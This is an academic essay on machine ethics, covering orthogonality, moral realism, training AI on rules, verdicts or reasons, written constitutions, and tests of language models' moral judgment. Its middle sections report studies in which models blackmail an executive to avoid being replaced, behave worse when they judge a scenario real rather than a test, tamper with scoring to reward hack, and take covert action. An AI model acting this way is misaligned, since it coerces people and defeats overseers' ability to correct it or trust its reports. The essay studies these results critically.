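Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for fearing superintelligent machines uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that machines may become so intelligent that people lose control of them. This requires general intelligence, like a human being's but greater. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is true if intelligence means skill at reaching a given goal. But human beings can also ask whether a goal is worth having. A person brought up to count grains of sand could give up that goal, so presumably a machine that surpasses people in every respect could too.

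Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary machine that plays the board game Go. People who worry about superintelligence expect such a machine to think about more than the game. It might realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it would win more often if it killed everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it would have the first two thoughts but not the third.

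Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider any of these thoughts but would have no reason to act on the last one. Suppose a machine that exists to make paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for deciding is the number of paperclips. Since changing its goal would almost always mean fewer paperclips, it keeps the goal. He allows for exceptions. If a more powerful machine promised to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for a change of goal, and to destroy paperclips otherwise, the first machine would agree to change for the sake of paperclips.

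Häggström's reply works for a machine that compares every option with one fixed goal. Reflection alone would not improve such a machine, however intelligent it was. But Häggström assumes that "better" can only mean better by the machine's present goal, which a realist denies, and he leaves moral realism open as a separate problem. It is also uncertain whether a real machine would have a single fixed goal. Dung finds some support for the idea in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much of a specified reward as possible. Programmers can train systems to be very good at collecting rewards that make little sense. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles picking up points without playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether programmers could produce a wide range of real-world abilities whatever reward they specified.

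Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, agrees with Müller and Cannon that moral judgment involves standing back from one's own motives and asking whether it would be good to act on them. He doubts that a system with a fixed reward can do this. A system that is uncertain of its goal and learns it by watching people comes closer. But even once it was sure what people wanted, it would still need to be able to ask whether giving them what they wanted was right. Sparks concludes that designers would have to find out how to build this capacity for reflection, and that greater intelligence would not automatically bring it.

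### Learning a goal and learning ethics

The orthogonality thesis, even if true, is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating it as evidence about which machines people are likely to build. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) accepts that an unethical superintelligence is possible but argues that an ethical one is more likely than Bostrom thinks.

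Petersen's argument starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal exactly. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper or nobody is left to use it. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its own goal. Petersen thinks it would do this by making its beliefs and aims fit together, much as Rawls's method does. To carry out long plans, it must also expect its later versions to share its aims. Since software can be copied and split, it would find no sharp line between a later version of itself and a descendant. By the same reasoning, it would see itself as a descendant of its designers and would consult their aims to understand its own. The designers' aims are connected with other people's, and a machine that tried to reconcile everyone's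 aims would be doing something very like ethics.

The weakest step is the one that leads back to the designers. A machine could know exactly why people built it and not care, just as people know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and use contraception anyway. Coherence may not be enough either. Gibbard has suggested that an emperor like Caligula could aim at as much suffering as possible and be perfectly coherent. Petersen also admits that his argument may not apply to a simple goal that programmers can specify fully, such as making objects of one exact shape and alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. An argument with several uncertain steps can hardly justify a much higher figure. If five independent steps were each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all were right would be 0.8⁵, or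 about 33%.

### Telling a machine to do what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered giving a machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. The designers would not need to solve ethics first, and the machine could correct their mistakes. Moral truths would not have to motivate the machine by themselves, because it would already have the desire to do what is right, which externalists think is required.

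However, the proposal assumes that "morally right" refers to something, that the machine could discover what it refers to, and that the designers could make this the machine's goal. If Clarke-Doane is right that "ought" could equally well refer to any of several properties, the instruction does not specify which one to follow. The machine would also resemble the father in Smith's objection, who cares about his daughter only because it is right. If it made a mistake in ethics, it would have no affection for anyone that might keep it from acting on the mistake.

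People might not like the right answer, either. If it were right to maximise pleasure, the machine might convert everything, including human beings, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom therefore considered a weaker goal, under which the machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, as long as it was morally *permissible*. He also suggested that the machine could follow those wishes alone if it found that there were no moral truths.

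The designer's task depends on both parts of the dispute. Even if there are no moral truths, we can still ask whether accepting a moral view motivates action.

| | Grasping or accepting a moral claim motivates | It does not motivate without a further desire |
|---|---|---|
| **There are moral truths** | Moral knowledge gives the machine some motive to act well. The designer must make it good at moral inquiry and prevent other goals from winning. | The machine could know what is right and ignore it. The designer must also give it a desire to do what is right, or to do particular things that are right. |
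| **There are no moral truths** | The machine acts on whatever moral view it accepts, and no moral truth can correct a bad one. The designer must choose the view. | The designer must choose both the view and the desire to follow it. An instruction to do what is truly right has no target. |

Since nobody knows which of these four situations is real, relying on moral knowledge alone would be reckless. Such knowledge gives a machine a motive to do what is truly right in only one of them, and even there the motive might be too weak.

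### What language models say and what they do

Researchers have begun to compare language models' stated moral judgments with their actions. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or contradicted those values. The questions covered eleven social topics and twelve cultures. The models' choices often failed to match their stated values, and the size of the gap varied with the model and the situation. But the models only chose between descriptions of actions, so the results may show inconsistency among their answers more than a gap between their stated values and their behavior.

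*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, came closer to testing conduct. The researchers gave sixteen models from several companies control of email accounts at imaginary firms. In some versions, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and also found information it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that such an act was unethical and then did it anyway. When the researchers explicitly instructed the models not to do such things, the rate for Claude Opus 4 fell to 37%.

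METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar in ordinary programming tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that obtained high scores by interfering with the scoring instead of solving the problem. When METR's researchers later asked one of the models whether the user had intended this, it answered no. So ignorance of what the user wanted does not explain the cheating.

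These models look like amoralists, but the results fit other descriptions too. A model might have some tendency to do what it calls right and a stronger one to complete its task, like a person who gives in to temptation. Or it might use "unethical" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, having learned when people apply the word. People also fail to act on what they say. Among students who read Rachels's essay, opinions about meat were only weakly related to the lunches they bought. Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models few good alternatives, so their percentages do not show how often models would act this way in normal use.

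A model may behave no better outside a test than in one. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It used coercion in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested.

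## How can a machine be taught values through reasons?

If a machine could know what is right and still not do it, its designers have to shape its conduct as well as its knowledge. They can give it rules, verdicts on particular cases, or the reasons behind them. Parents use all three. Mary's mother probably told her never to push in, scolded her when she did, and explained that the other people had been waiting. Mary would not know from the rule alone what to do when a shop opens a second till, and scolding alone might have taught her to wait her turn only when her mother was watching. The explanation helps with both problems if Mary understands it and cares about the people waiting.

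### Rules

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built MedEthEx, the early program for advising doctors, and wanted people to be able to read its rule. The program inferred from an ethicist's verdicts that a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. In 2010 the Andersons described a small robot that used a similar rule to decide when to remind a patient about medicine and when to report a refusal. They later built GenEth to find such principles in other fields, including assisted driving. To test its principles, they asked five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, 28 questions. The ethicists' answers matched the system's 88% of the time.

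A nurse who disagrees with a rule like this can point to the part she thinks is wrong. But the Andersons' programs take their principles from people's verdicts. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) think in *Taking Principles Seriously* that no machine should get its principles that way. People often behave in racist ways, but it does not follow that they should. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. Kim and colleagues therefore want philosophers to supply the principles and machine learning to supply only facts.

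Their first principle is that a person's reasons for an action must be consistent with everyone acting the same way for the same reasons. Suppose that someone steals a watch from a shop because she would like it and can get away with it. Kim and colleagues express the test that her plan must pass in logical notation:

◇ₐ P[ ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ]

Here C₁(a) means that the person *a* wants an item on display, C₂(a) that she can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that she steals it. The double arrow means that a person takes those conditions to justify the theft. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So the thief must be able to believe that everybody could steal for her reasons while she still gets away with it. She can't, because shops would lock up their watches. The principle determines what to test, and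 a machine could learn the relevant fact by surveying shopkeepers. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to save time also fails the test if other drivers would ignore sirens once all ambulance drivers did the same.

This test also rules out queue-jumping by a man who willingly lets others do the same, which Samuel Clarke's rule did not. His reason is that he will save time, but he would save none if everyone in a hurry went straight to the front.

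Kim and colleagues add two more principles, that an action should create at least as much benefit as any other permissible action, and that it should respect other people's autonomy by not conflicting with their ethical plans. They apply the autonomy principle to a driver who sees a pedestrian dash into the road while another car follows close behind. Failing to brake would certainly conflict with the pedestrian's plans. Braking might not conflict with the other driver's plans, because she might manage to stop, so the first driver must brake. That conclusion seems right, but the test depends only on whether a safe outcome is possible. The first driver would still have to brake if a crash were 99% likely and the vehicle behind were a full school bus.

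Arvan's *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* argues that the existing ways of building ethical machines all run into problems like this, because a machine has to interpret any principle before applying it. Designers can fix the interpretation, but then the machine will follow it where almost nobody would. A machine with a strict rule against lying would tell a murderer where his victims are. Programming in exceptions does not help much, since people don't agree on what they should be. Designers can instead let the machine choose among interpretations, but then it may find a convenient one, like someone who watches an enemy drown and says he didn't *kill* him. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm concludes that it should enslave them to protect them. Forbidding that conclusion outright would bring back the first problem, because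 Arvan thinks a temporary takeover might be justified if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war. The remaining option is to let the machine learn interpretations from human behaviour, but it may then learn to steal and kill as people do, only more effectively. Arvan thinks people avoid the problem by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating over what their principles should mean, and that machines built to do the same could become better at it than we are.

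Arvan wrote before large language models, which have changed the problem. A current model applies words such as "harm" and "innocent" much as its users do, so designers no longer have to choose between a rigid definition and an open one. But the model learned this from human writing, so designers have in effect taken the third option and have to deal with whatever else the model learned.

### Verdicts

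The largest collection of moral verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had gathered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most visitors chose to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

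Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues showed how a machine could apply such answers. They used the decisions of about 1.3 million visitors to estimate each person's preferences, then combined the estimates into a program that in effect holds an election on each new dilemma.

An election among these voters may be a poor way to decide who should die. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, educated men. They also tended to spare people of high social status over homeless people. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that when people could also choose to treat the two groups equally, most did so, which suggests that some of the preferences recorded by the Moral Machine arose because it did not offer that option. The website also didn't record the reasons for people's choices. A visitor who spared a child may have thought that children have more years to live, or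 that they are less to blame for being in the road. These reasons would lead to different verdicts on a child who had run out against a red light.

Delphi, a system that Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released in 2021, covered much more of everyday morality. They trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from paid workers in the United States, about situations described in a sentence or two. Human raters agreed with about 92% of its verdicts on new situations. Its verdicts also changed with context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong.

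After the researchers put Delphi online, users quickly found worse answers. It said that one should commit genocide if it made everybody happy, and that being a white man was more morally acceptable than being a black woman. The first answer suggests that Delphi treated the phrase about making everybody happy as a point in favour of an action. A system that does this can match nearly all of people's verdicts, because making everybody happy does count in favour of an action in most of the situations they describe. It doesn't need to learn *why* happiness matters, or that the victims of a genocide are among the people whose happiness counts.

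Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, adds that the verdicts of such systems are hard to contest. If nobody can identify the grounds for a verdict, a person who thinks it unfair has no reasoning to dispute. Someone who rejects Delphi's verdict about the bear, for example, can only say that it is wrong.

### Reasons that can defeat each other

The philosopher John Horty worked out a logic for reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). He borrowed it from research on how computers should handle generalisations with exceptions. If we learn that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion if we then learn that Tweety is a penguin. Horty treats a reason for acting as a default of this kind, which supports an act unless something defeats it.

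Suppose that a robot collects medicine for a patient who cannot leave home. Its designers give it two reasons:

- r₁: if other people are already waiting, wait your turn;
- r₂: if the patient needs the medicine urgently, go to the front.

In Horty's logic, a reason is *triggered* when its condition is true. It is *defeated* when another triggered reason has higher priority and supports an incompatible act. The robot acts on the triggered reasons that are not defeated.

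The designers worry that the robot will shove people aside, so they rank r₁ above r₂. One morning the patient runs out of insulin and her blood sugar is dangerously high. Five people are waiting at the pharmacy. The situation triggers both reasons, r₁ defeats r₂, and the robot waits. When it gets home, the patient's daughter tells it that it should have gone to the front because her mother needed the insulin urgently. The program can infer from this that r₂ outranks r₁, and it changes the priority.

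| | Triggered reasons | Priority | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit: queue, urgent need | r₁ and r₂ | r₁ above r₂ | Waits |
| After the correction: queue, urgent need | r₁ and r₂ | r₂ above r₁ | Goes to the front |
| A later visit: queue, mild headache | r₁ | r₂ above r₁ | Waits |

If the daughter had said only that the robot should have gone to the front, the robot could not have told whether this was because of the insulin, the length of the queue or the time of day. Because she gave a reason, one correction is enough to settle what the robot should do about the headache.

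On the second visit r₁ is defeated but remains a reason, so the robot still has grounds for explaining itself to the people it passes. Horty also distinguishes a reason outweighed by another reason from one removed by a new fact. If the patient's glucose monitor turns out to be faulty, r₂ no longer supports going to the front, whatever its priority.

In 2024 Kevin Baum, Lisa Dargasz and colleagues proposed building this logic into a reinforcement learning system. The logic determines which actions the undefeated reasons allow, and the learner may choose only among those. The robot could learn the fastest route to the pharmacy from its rewards, but it could not learn to push in to save more time. A moral judge who objects to one of the system's actions names the right action and the reason for it, and the program then adds the reason or changes a priority.

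The worry about post hoc justification is easy to answer for a machine built like this. If it cites the patient's urgent need, that is why it went to the front, because the program would otherwise have made it wait. The causal claim is true of this machine by design, but its design doesn't guarantee the justification claim. The robot ranks r₂ above r₁ only because the daughter told it to, much as Eleanor stopped eating meat on her friend's word, and a selfish daughter could have taught it that her own errands outrank everybody else's.

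Judges may also contradict each other. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty suggested in 2022 that a machine could acquire priorities one case at a time, as common-law courts do. A court has to respect earlier decisions but can treat a new case differently if it can point to a relevant difference. This keeps the priorities consistent, but somebody still has to supply a great many of them. Fifty reasons form 1,225 pairs, not counting combinations in which several weaker reasons might together defeat a stronger one.

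### Why a single reward is not enough

Most researchers who use reinforcement learning take a simpler approach and treat moral good as one more thing to reward. Knoks and Slavkovik argued in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) that this leaves out the structure of moral reasons. Their example is a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. She should save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why she ought to apologise afterwards. A reward is just a number, so a system with only a moral reward has only one kind of moral reason.

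Suppose a machine loses 1,000 points if it lets a child drown, 10 if it breaks a promise and 10 if it tramples a flowerbed. It will save the child even if it has to break the promise or trample the flowerbed to do so. But if it keeps only the total, a loss of 10, it can't tell afterwards which of the two it did, and they call for different apologies. A single reward can therefore produce the right act, but it leaves the machine without a record of why the act was right. People need that record when they want an explanation or want to correct a mistake.

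Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give their systems a separate reward for each value and rank the values in a fixed order. The system does as well as it can by the highest value, then by the second highest, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik consider this an improvement, because the system can have different kinds of moral reason. But because the order is fixed, a machine that ranks the welfare of children above promises will break a promise in order to rescue a drowning child, and also in order to get a child's balloon out of a tree. Most philosophers think that the relative importance of two considerations can depend on the case. Horty's logic allows for this if we treat "a child is drowning" and "a child has lost a balloon" as separate reasons, but the machine then has even more priorities to learn.

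### Written constitutions

Horty's logic works only if someone has already described the world in terms such as "urgent need". Language models can read both the description and the reasons in ordinary English. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a short list of written principles. The model first answers a request that invites a harmful answer, then criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers train it on the rewritten version. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the researchers use these choices as the reward. People wrote the principles but did not have to label thousands of harmful answers. The principles were brief instructions, such as to choose the less harmful answer, and mostly came without explanations.

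Deliberative alignment, a method that Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in December 2024, makes more use of reasoning. The researchers show a model the company's written safety policies and have it reason about which parts apply to a request before it answers. They then remove the policies from the best examples and train the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policies and reason from them without being shown them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used the method to teach models principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. Because this compares the model before and after training, we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the principles.

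In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which consists mostly of explanation. Anthropic writes that it generally prefers to cultivate good judgment and to explain any rules it sets, partly because training a model in one narrow behavior may change how it sees itself more broadly. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings, even when this does not serve the person, might conclude that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A few rules remain absolute, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic explains these too, but tells Claude to keep them even if it meets an argument against them that it cannot answer.

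Anthropic uses "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever those words normally mean, with whatever status the true metaethics gives them, and it declines to choose a theory of what that status is. This would be simplest if the words referred to something definite, such as an objective truth or a natural point of human consensus. Anthropic allows that ethics may instead depend on people's attitudes or culture, be indeterminate, or rest on a confusion. It argues that people can try to be good without settling these questions first, and that Claude can too. It also wants Claude to approach moral questions as it would open empirical ones and to take intuitions seriously as data, which is close to reflective equilibrium.

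This is a reasonable way to write for readers who disagree about metaethics, but like Bostrom's instruction to do what is morally right, it does not settle which of Clarke-Doane's rival "oughts" the machine should follow. As a practical safeguard, Anthropic wants Claude to be free to reach unusual moral conclusions in discussion but to keep a strong preference for conventional behaviour, and to treat a serious conflict with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This safeguard would make a computer distrust its argument if it concluded that it should enslave humanity, but it would also have made an eighteenth-century machine distrust an argument for abolishing slavery, though the machine could still have made the case for abolition.

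### Examples of good conduct against explained reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, and tested it in three situations like the blackmail experiment, where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. It did so in 22% of runs on average.

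The researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI system behaved well. Although every example showed a system resisting much the same temptation as in the tests, the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new answers to such situations by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to be honest and open, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers showed equally good conduct but tended to include explicit reasoning about ethics and values.

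| What the researchers added to the model's training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct (about 30 million tokens, or pieces of words) | 15% |
| Examples of good conduct with more ethical reasoning (about the same amount) | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
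| The same kind of advice without a final revision | 19% |

The most interesting case is the advice in the last two rows, where a person faces the dilemma and the model only helps them think about it. Yet this material worked as well as about 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check of its behaviour. Understanding what is wrong with breaking rules to reach a goal could help a model both advise a user about a copyright dispute and refrain from blackmailing an executive. If the model had merely learned not to blackmail executives, there would be no obvious reason for it to improve from giving such advice.

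However, the experiment changed more than the reasons. The extra instructions told the model to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the second set of examples may have taught somewhat different values as well as better explanations. A cleaner test would keep the actions and values the same and remove only the sentences that explain them. The last row also shows that explanation is not enough by itself. In the final revision, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. The unrevised advice came from a model instructed to follow the constitution's spirit and presumably contained reasons too, but it had very little effect.

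In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and their narrators described what the characters did and why. The researchers say they do not know what made the stories work, and that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked equally well. They also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models.

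### Should moral values come first?

Delphi's designers collected moral judgments, and the Andersons looked for moral principles. Both started with morality, which Sharadin thinks is a mistake. Honesty and kindness are values, but so are humour, good manners, prudence and accurate belief, and a useful machine needs to recognise them all. He reconstructs three assumptions that would justify teaching moral values first and doubts each one.

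Sharadin disputes the assumption that morality matters more than other kinds of value, since a trivial discourtesy to someone does not outweigh an enormous benefit to oneself. Insensitivity to morality is not always the greater danger either, because a machine that cannot tell true beliefs from false ones could do terrible harm while pursuing good aims. The assumption that methods for teaching morality will also work for other values is doubtful too, because a written description may be enough to judge a broken promise, but nobody can judge a piece of music from one.

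The third assumption is that values affect each other only by outweighing each other. If that were so, designers could teach each value separately and add the weights later. Sharadin's counterexample is about a joke that may become funnier when we learn that its target is a cruel man, and less funny if its target is someone we love. Here the moral facts change how funny the joke is, rather than just being weighed against its humour. A machine that learned only about morality would get such cases wrong, and one that learned only about humour might too.

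This fits one finding about language models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines 66 values that developers want their models to have, and measures how training a model to follow one value affects its behaviour on the others. The effects are often unexpected. Measurements of a model's internal activity while it applied the values predicted these effects much better than comparisons of the values' descriptions did. So designers cannot reliably predict from the descriptions alone which values a model will learn together. But this result is about how models learn, and it could hold even if the values themselves were quite separate.

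Sharadin's objection counts more against Delphi than against a model trained on a constitution. Such a model is trained on a vast number of jokes, reviews and etiquette columns before developers teach it ethics, and Anthropic's document covers helpfulness and practical judgment as well as ethics. But his conclusion applies to both, because even a machine that recognised every value in a situation would still have to decide whether to tell a joke that is funny but cruel. Sharadin thinks developers cannot stay neutral and must either make such decisions openly or leave them to users.

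### Three views of the same training

If a robot ranks its errands above a stranger's emergency, a cognitivist will say that it has made a mistake. She can treat the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions as testimony, but nobody has checked whether the witnesses are reliable. She has the same doubt about training on human ratings. Sharadin compares that training to building a device that can adopt any opinion about how heavy things are, when we wanted a scale. She would rather we explained our reasons to the machine, because a pupil who has the reasons can sometimes discover that the teacher was wrong. For example, Claude could in principle notice that Anthropic's explanation of a rule does not support the rule.

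A noncognitivist thinks there is no moral fact for the machine to get wrong, so she will be less troubled by a method that rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest, which is roughly how she thinks people acquire moral attitudes. She would regard the priority between r₁ and r₂ as something like a plan for what to do when both apply. But she still has good reason to prefer training on reasons. Facts about the patient bear on what to do, and a machine that has a general attitude and can identify what it depends on will behave more consistently than one with many separate reactions. If two developers agree about all the facts and still want different priorities, she will not expect more research to show which of them is right.

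Much of this fits a culturalist view. The Moral Machine's visitors answered differently by region, and Delphi learned the outlook of American crowdworkers. A culturalist would read a constitution as one company's norms. She can also explain well why Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, it falls back on what it learned from earlier training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about treacherous machines. In one of their tests, the model misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this view, the researchers corrected the influence of that fiction by training the model on better stories.

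The culturalist's explanation and the cognitivist's lead to different predictions. Researchers could train separate models on two sets of stories in which an AI system refuses to blackmail someone. In the first set, it refuses because of what blackmail does to the victim, and in the second, because it would probably get caught. If models only copy what the characters do, both sets should prevent blackmail equally well. If the reasons make a difference, models trained on the second set should be more willing to blackmail when nobody is likely to find out. Even then, a culturalist could say that the models had absorbed the characters' reasons along with their behavior, as children do.

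## Do language models respond to moral reasons or imitate moral talk?

A model trained on people's moral explanations may have learned which facts matter and why, or only how such explanations usually go. We can't tell which by just reading its answers, because both kinds of model would write fluently about fairness and harm. A more useful test is to change the case and see whether the model's verdict changes.

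Suppose we ask a language model about a man in a hurry who cuts ahead of five people in line at a pharmacy. The model replies that he acted wrongly because he made the others wait longer. If the model responds to moral reasons, its verdict should change when a morally relevant fact changes, stay the same when an irrelevant one does, and depend on the reason it gave.

| What we change | What should happen to the verdict |
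|---|---|
| A relevant fact: the man had been at the front and left only to help a woman who had fallen | It changes |
| An irrelevant fact: it is raining, and the pharmacy is in Leeds | It stays the same |
| The fact behind the stated reason: he only picks up a parcel left for him on the counter, and nobody waits any longer | It changes, or at least becomes milder |

No single test is enough. A model that calls everything wrong would never change its verdict because of the rain, and one that answers at random would sometimes excuse the man who had helped somebody. The parcel case is the hardest to interpret. If the model condemns the man as strongly as before but now gives his unfair advantage as the reason, its first verdict did not depend much on the delay. The model may have responded to a good reason and stated a different one.

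### Changing things that should not matter

Many experiments have changed only the form of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers depended on whether the two options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

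In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people. A second study, with 490 participants, found the same bias and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever action the "no" recommended.

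For instance, a nurse might ask "Should I report my colleague's mistake?" and then "Should I keep quiet about my colleague's mistake?" If the model answers no both times, it has given her contradictory advice, and nothing about her situation could justify a preference for the word "no". The bias towards inaction is easier to defend, because an adviser who knows a stranger's situation only from a paragraph has some reason not to recommend anything drastic.

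van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite the posts in various ways and asked four others who was to blame: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024 or 2025. They also varied the instructions, using a sample of 100 unaltered posts.

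| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (they asked three times) | 8.3% |
| A small detail, such as the weather, or one sentence | 7.5% |
| The style, keeping the first person but not the forum's language | 21.3% |
| The narrator, so that the post described "the main person" | 27.3% |
| The order, so that the explanation came before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions | 22.5% |

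Changing small details therefore made no more difference than asking again. Changing the narrator made a large difference, but that change may be relevant. Someone who describes his own quarrel may leave out whatever counts against him, so a careful judge might treat his account differently from a neutral one. Moving the instructions is a clearer test, because their position gives no information about the quarrel. When the researchers moved them from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 39% of the posts.

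Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The facts of the quarrel were the same, though his confidence might be weak evidence of how he had spoken to her.

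In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) also used easier cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run driver. They put a short, unrelated story, such as one about a foul smell, before each case. In the easier cases, unpleasant stories lowered a small model's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average. The model was Llama-3.2-3B. The stories often had no significant effect on GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

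Kilov, Guyot and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026) than several of them had in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They took 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4 and added irrelevant details, unrelated conversations or the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used. They asked eight current models to list the morally relevant features of each case and measured how similar in meaning the lists were with and without the additions. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

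These results are compatible with the others. A model can list the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently, and in a close case a small difference can reverse the verdict. The measure also doesn't assess the quality of a list, so a model that made the same mistake twice would score well. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on cases without distractions.

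### Changing things that should matter

A model that ignored every change would look stable in such experiments. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Roughly, a model performs well if it gives appropriate answers, and is competent if it gives them because of the relevant considerations. The paper describes three obstacles to testing for competence: a model may imitate reasoning without understanding it, which the paper calls the facsimile problem; moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral; and people around the world hold different moral views.

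Stanford's lecture *Moral evaluations*, which discusses the facsimile problem, shows a picture of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse was reacting to people's unconscious movements, which more sums of the usual kind would not have revealed.

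In the lecture's moral example, a couple want a child but the husband is infertile. In one version, the husband's father agrees to help but insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Both stories contain a father, his son's wife and a pregnancy. A model that had only learned to associate those words with incest would condemn both, whereas one that responded to the deception and the lack of consent would distinguish them.

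Tests like this need cases that look alike but differ morally, and there is less evidence from such cases. Delphi passed one such test with its verdicts about killing a bear but failed another with its verdict about genocide. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, some of the added sentences were arguably relevant, such as the narrator's admission that he had reacted this way before, and the models then blamed him more often, as one would expect. But among the additions meant to make the narrator look worse, the largest effect (4.3 percentage points) came from a sentence saying that most people he had talked to thought he was wrong. Other people's opinions may be evidence that he acted badly, but they would not make his action bad.

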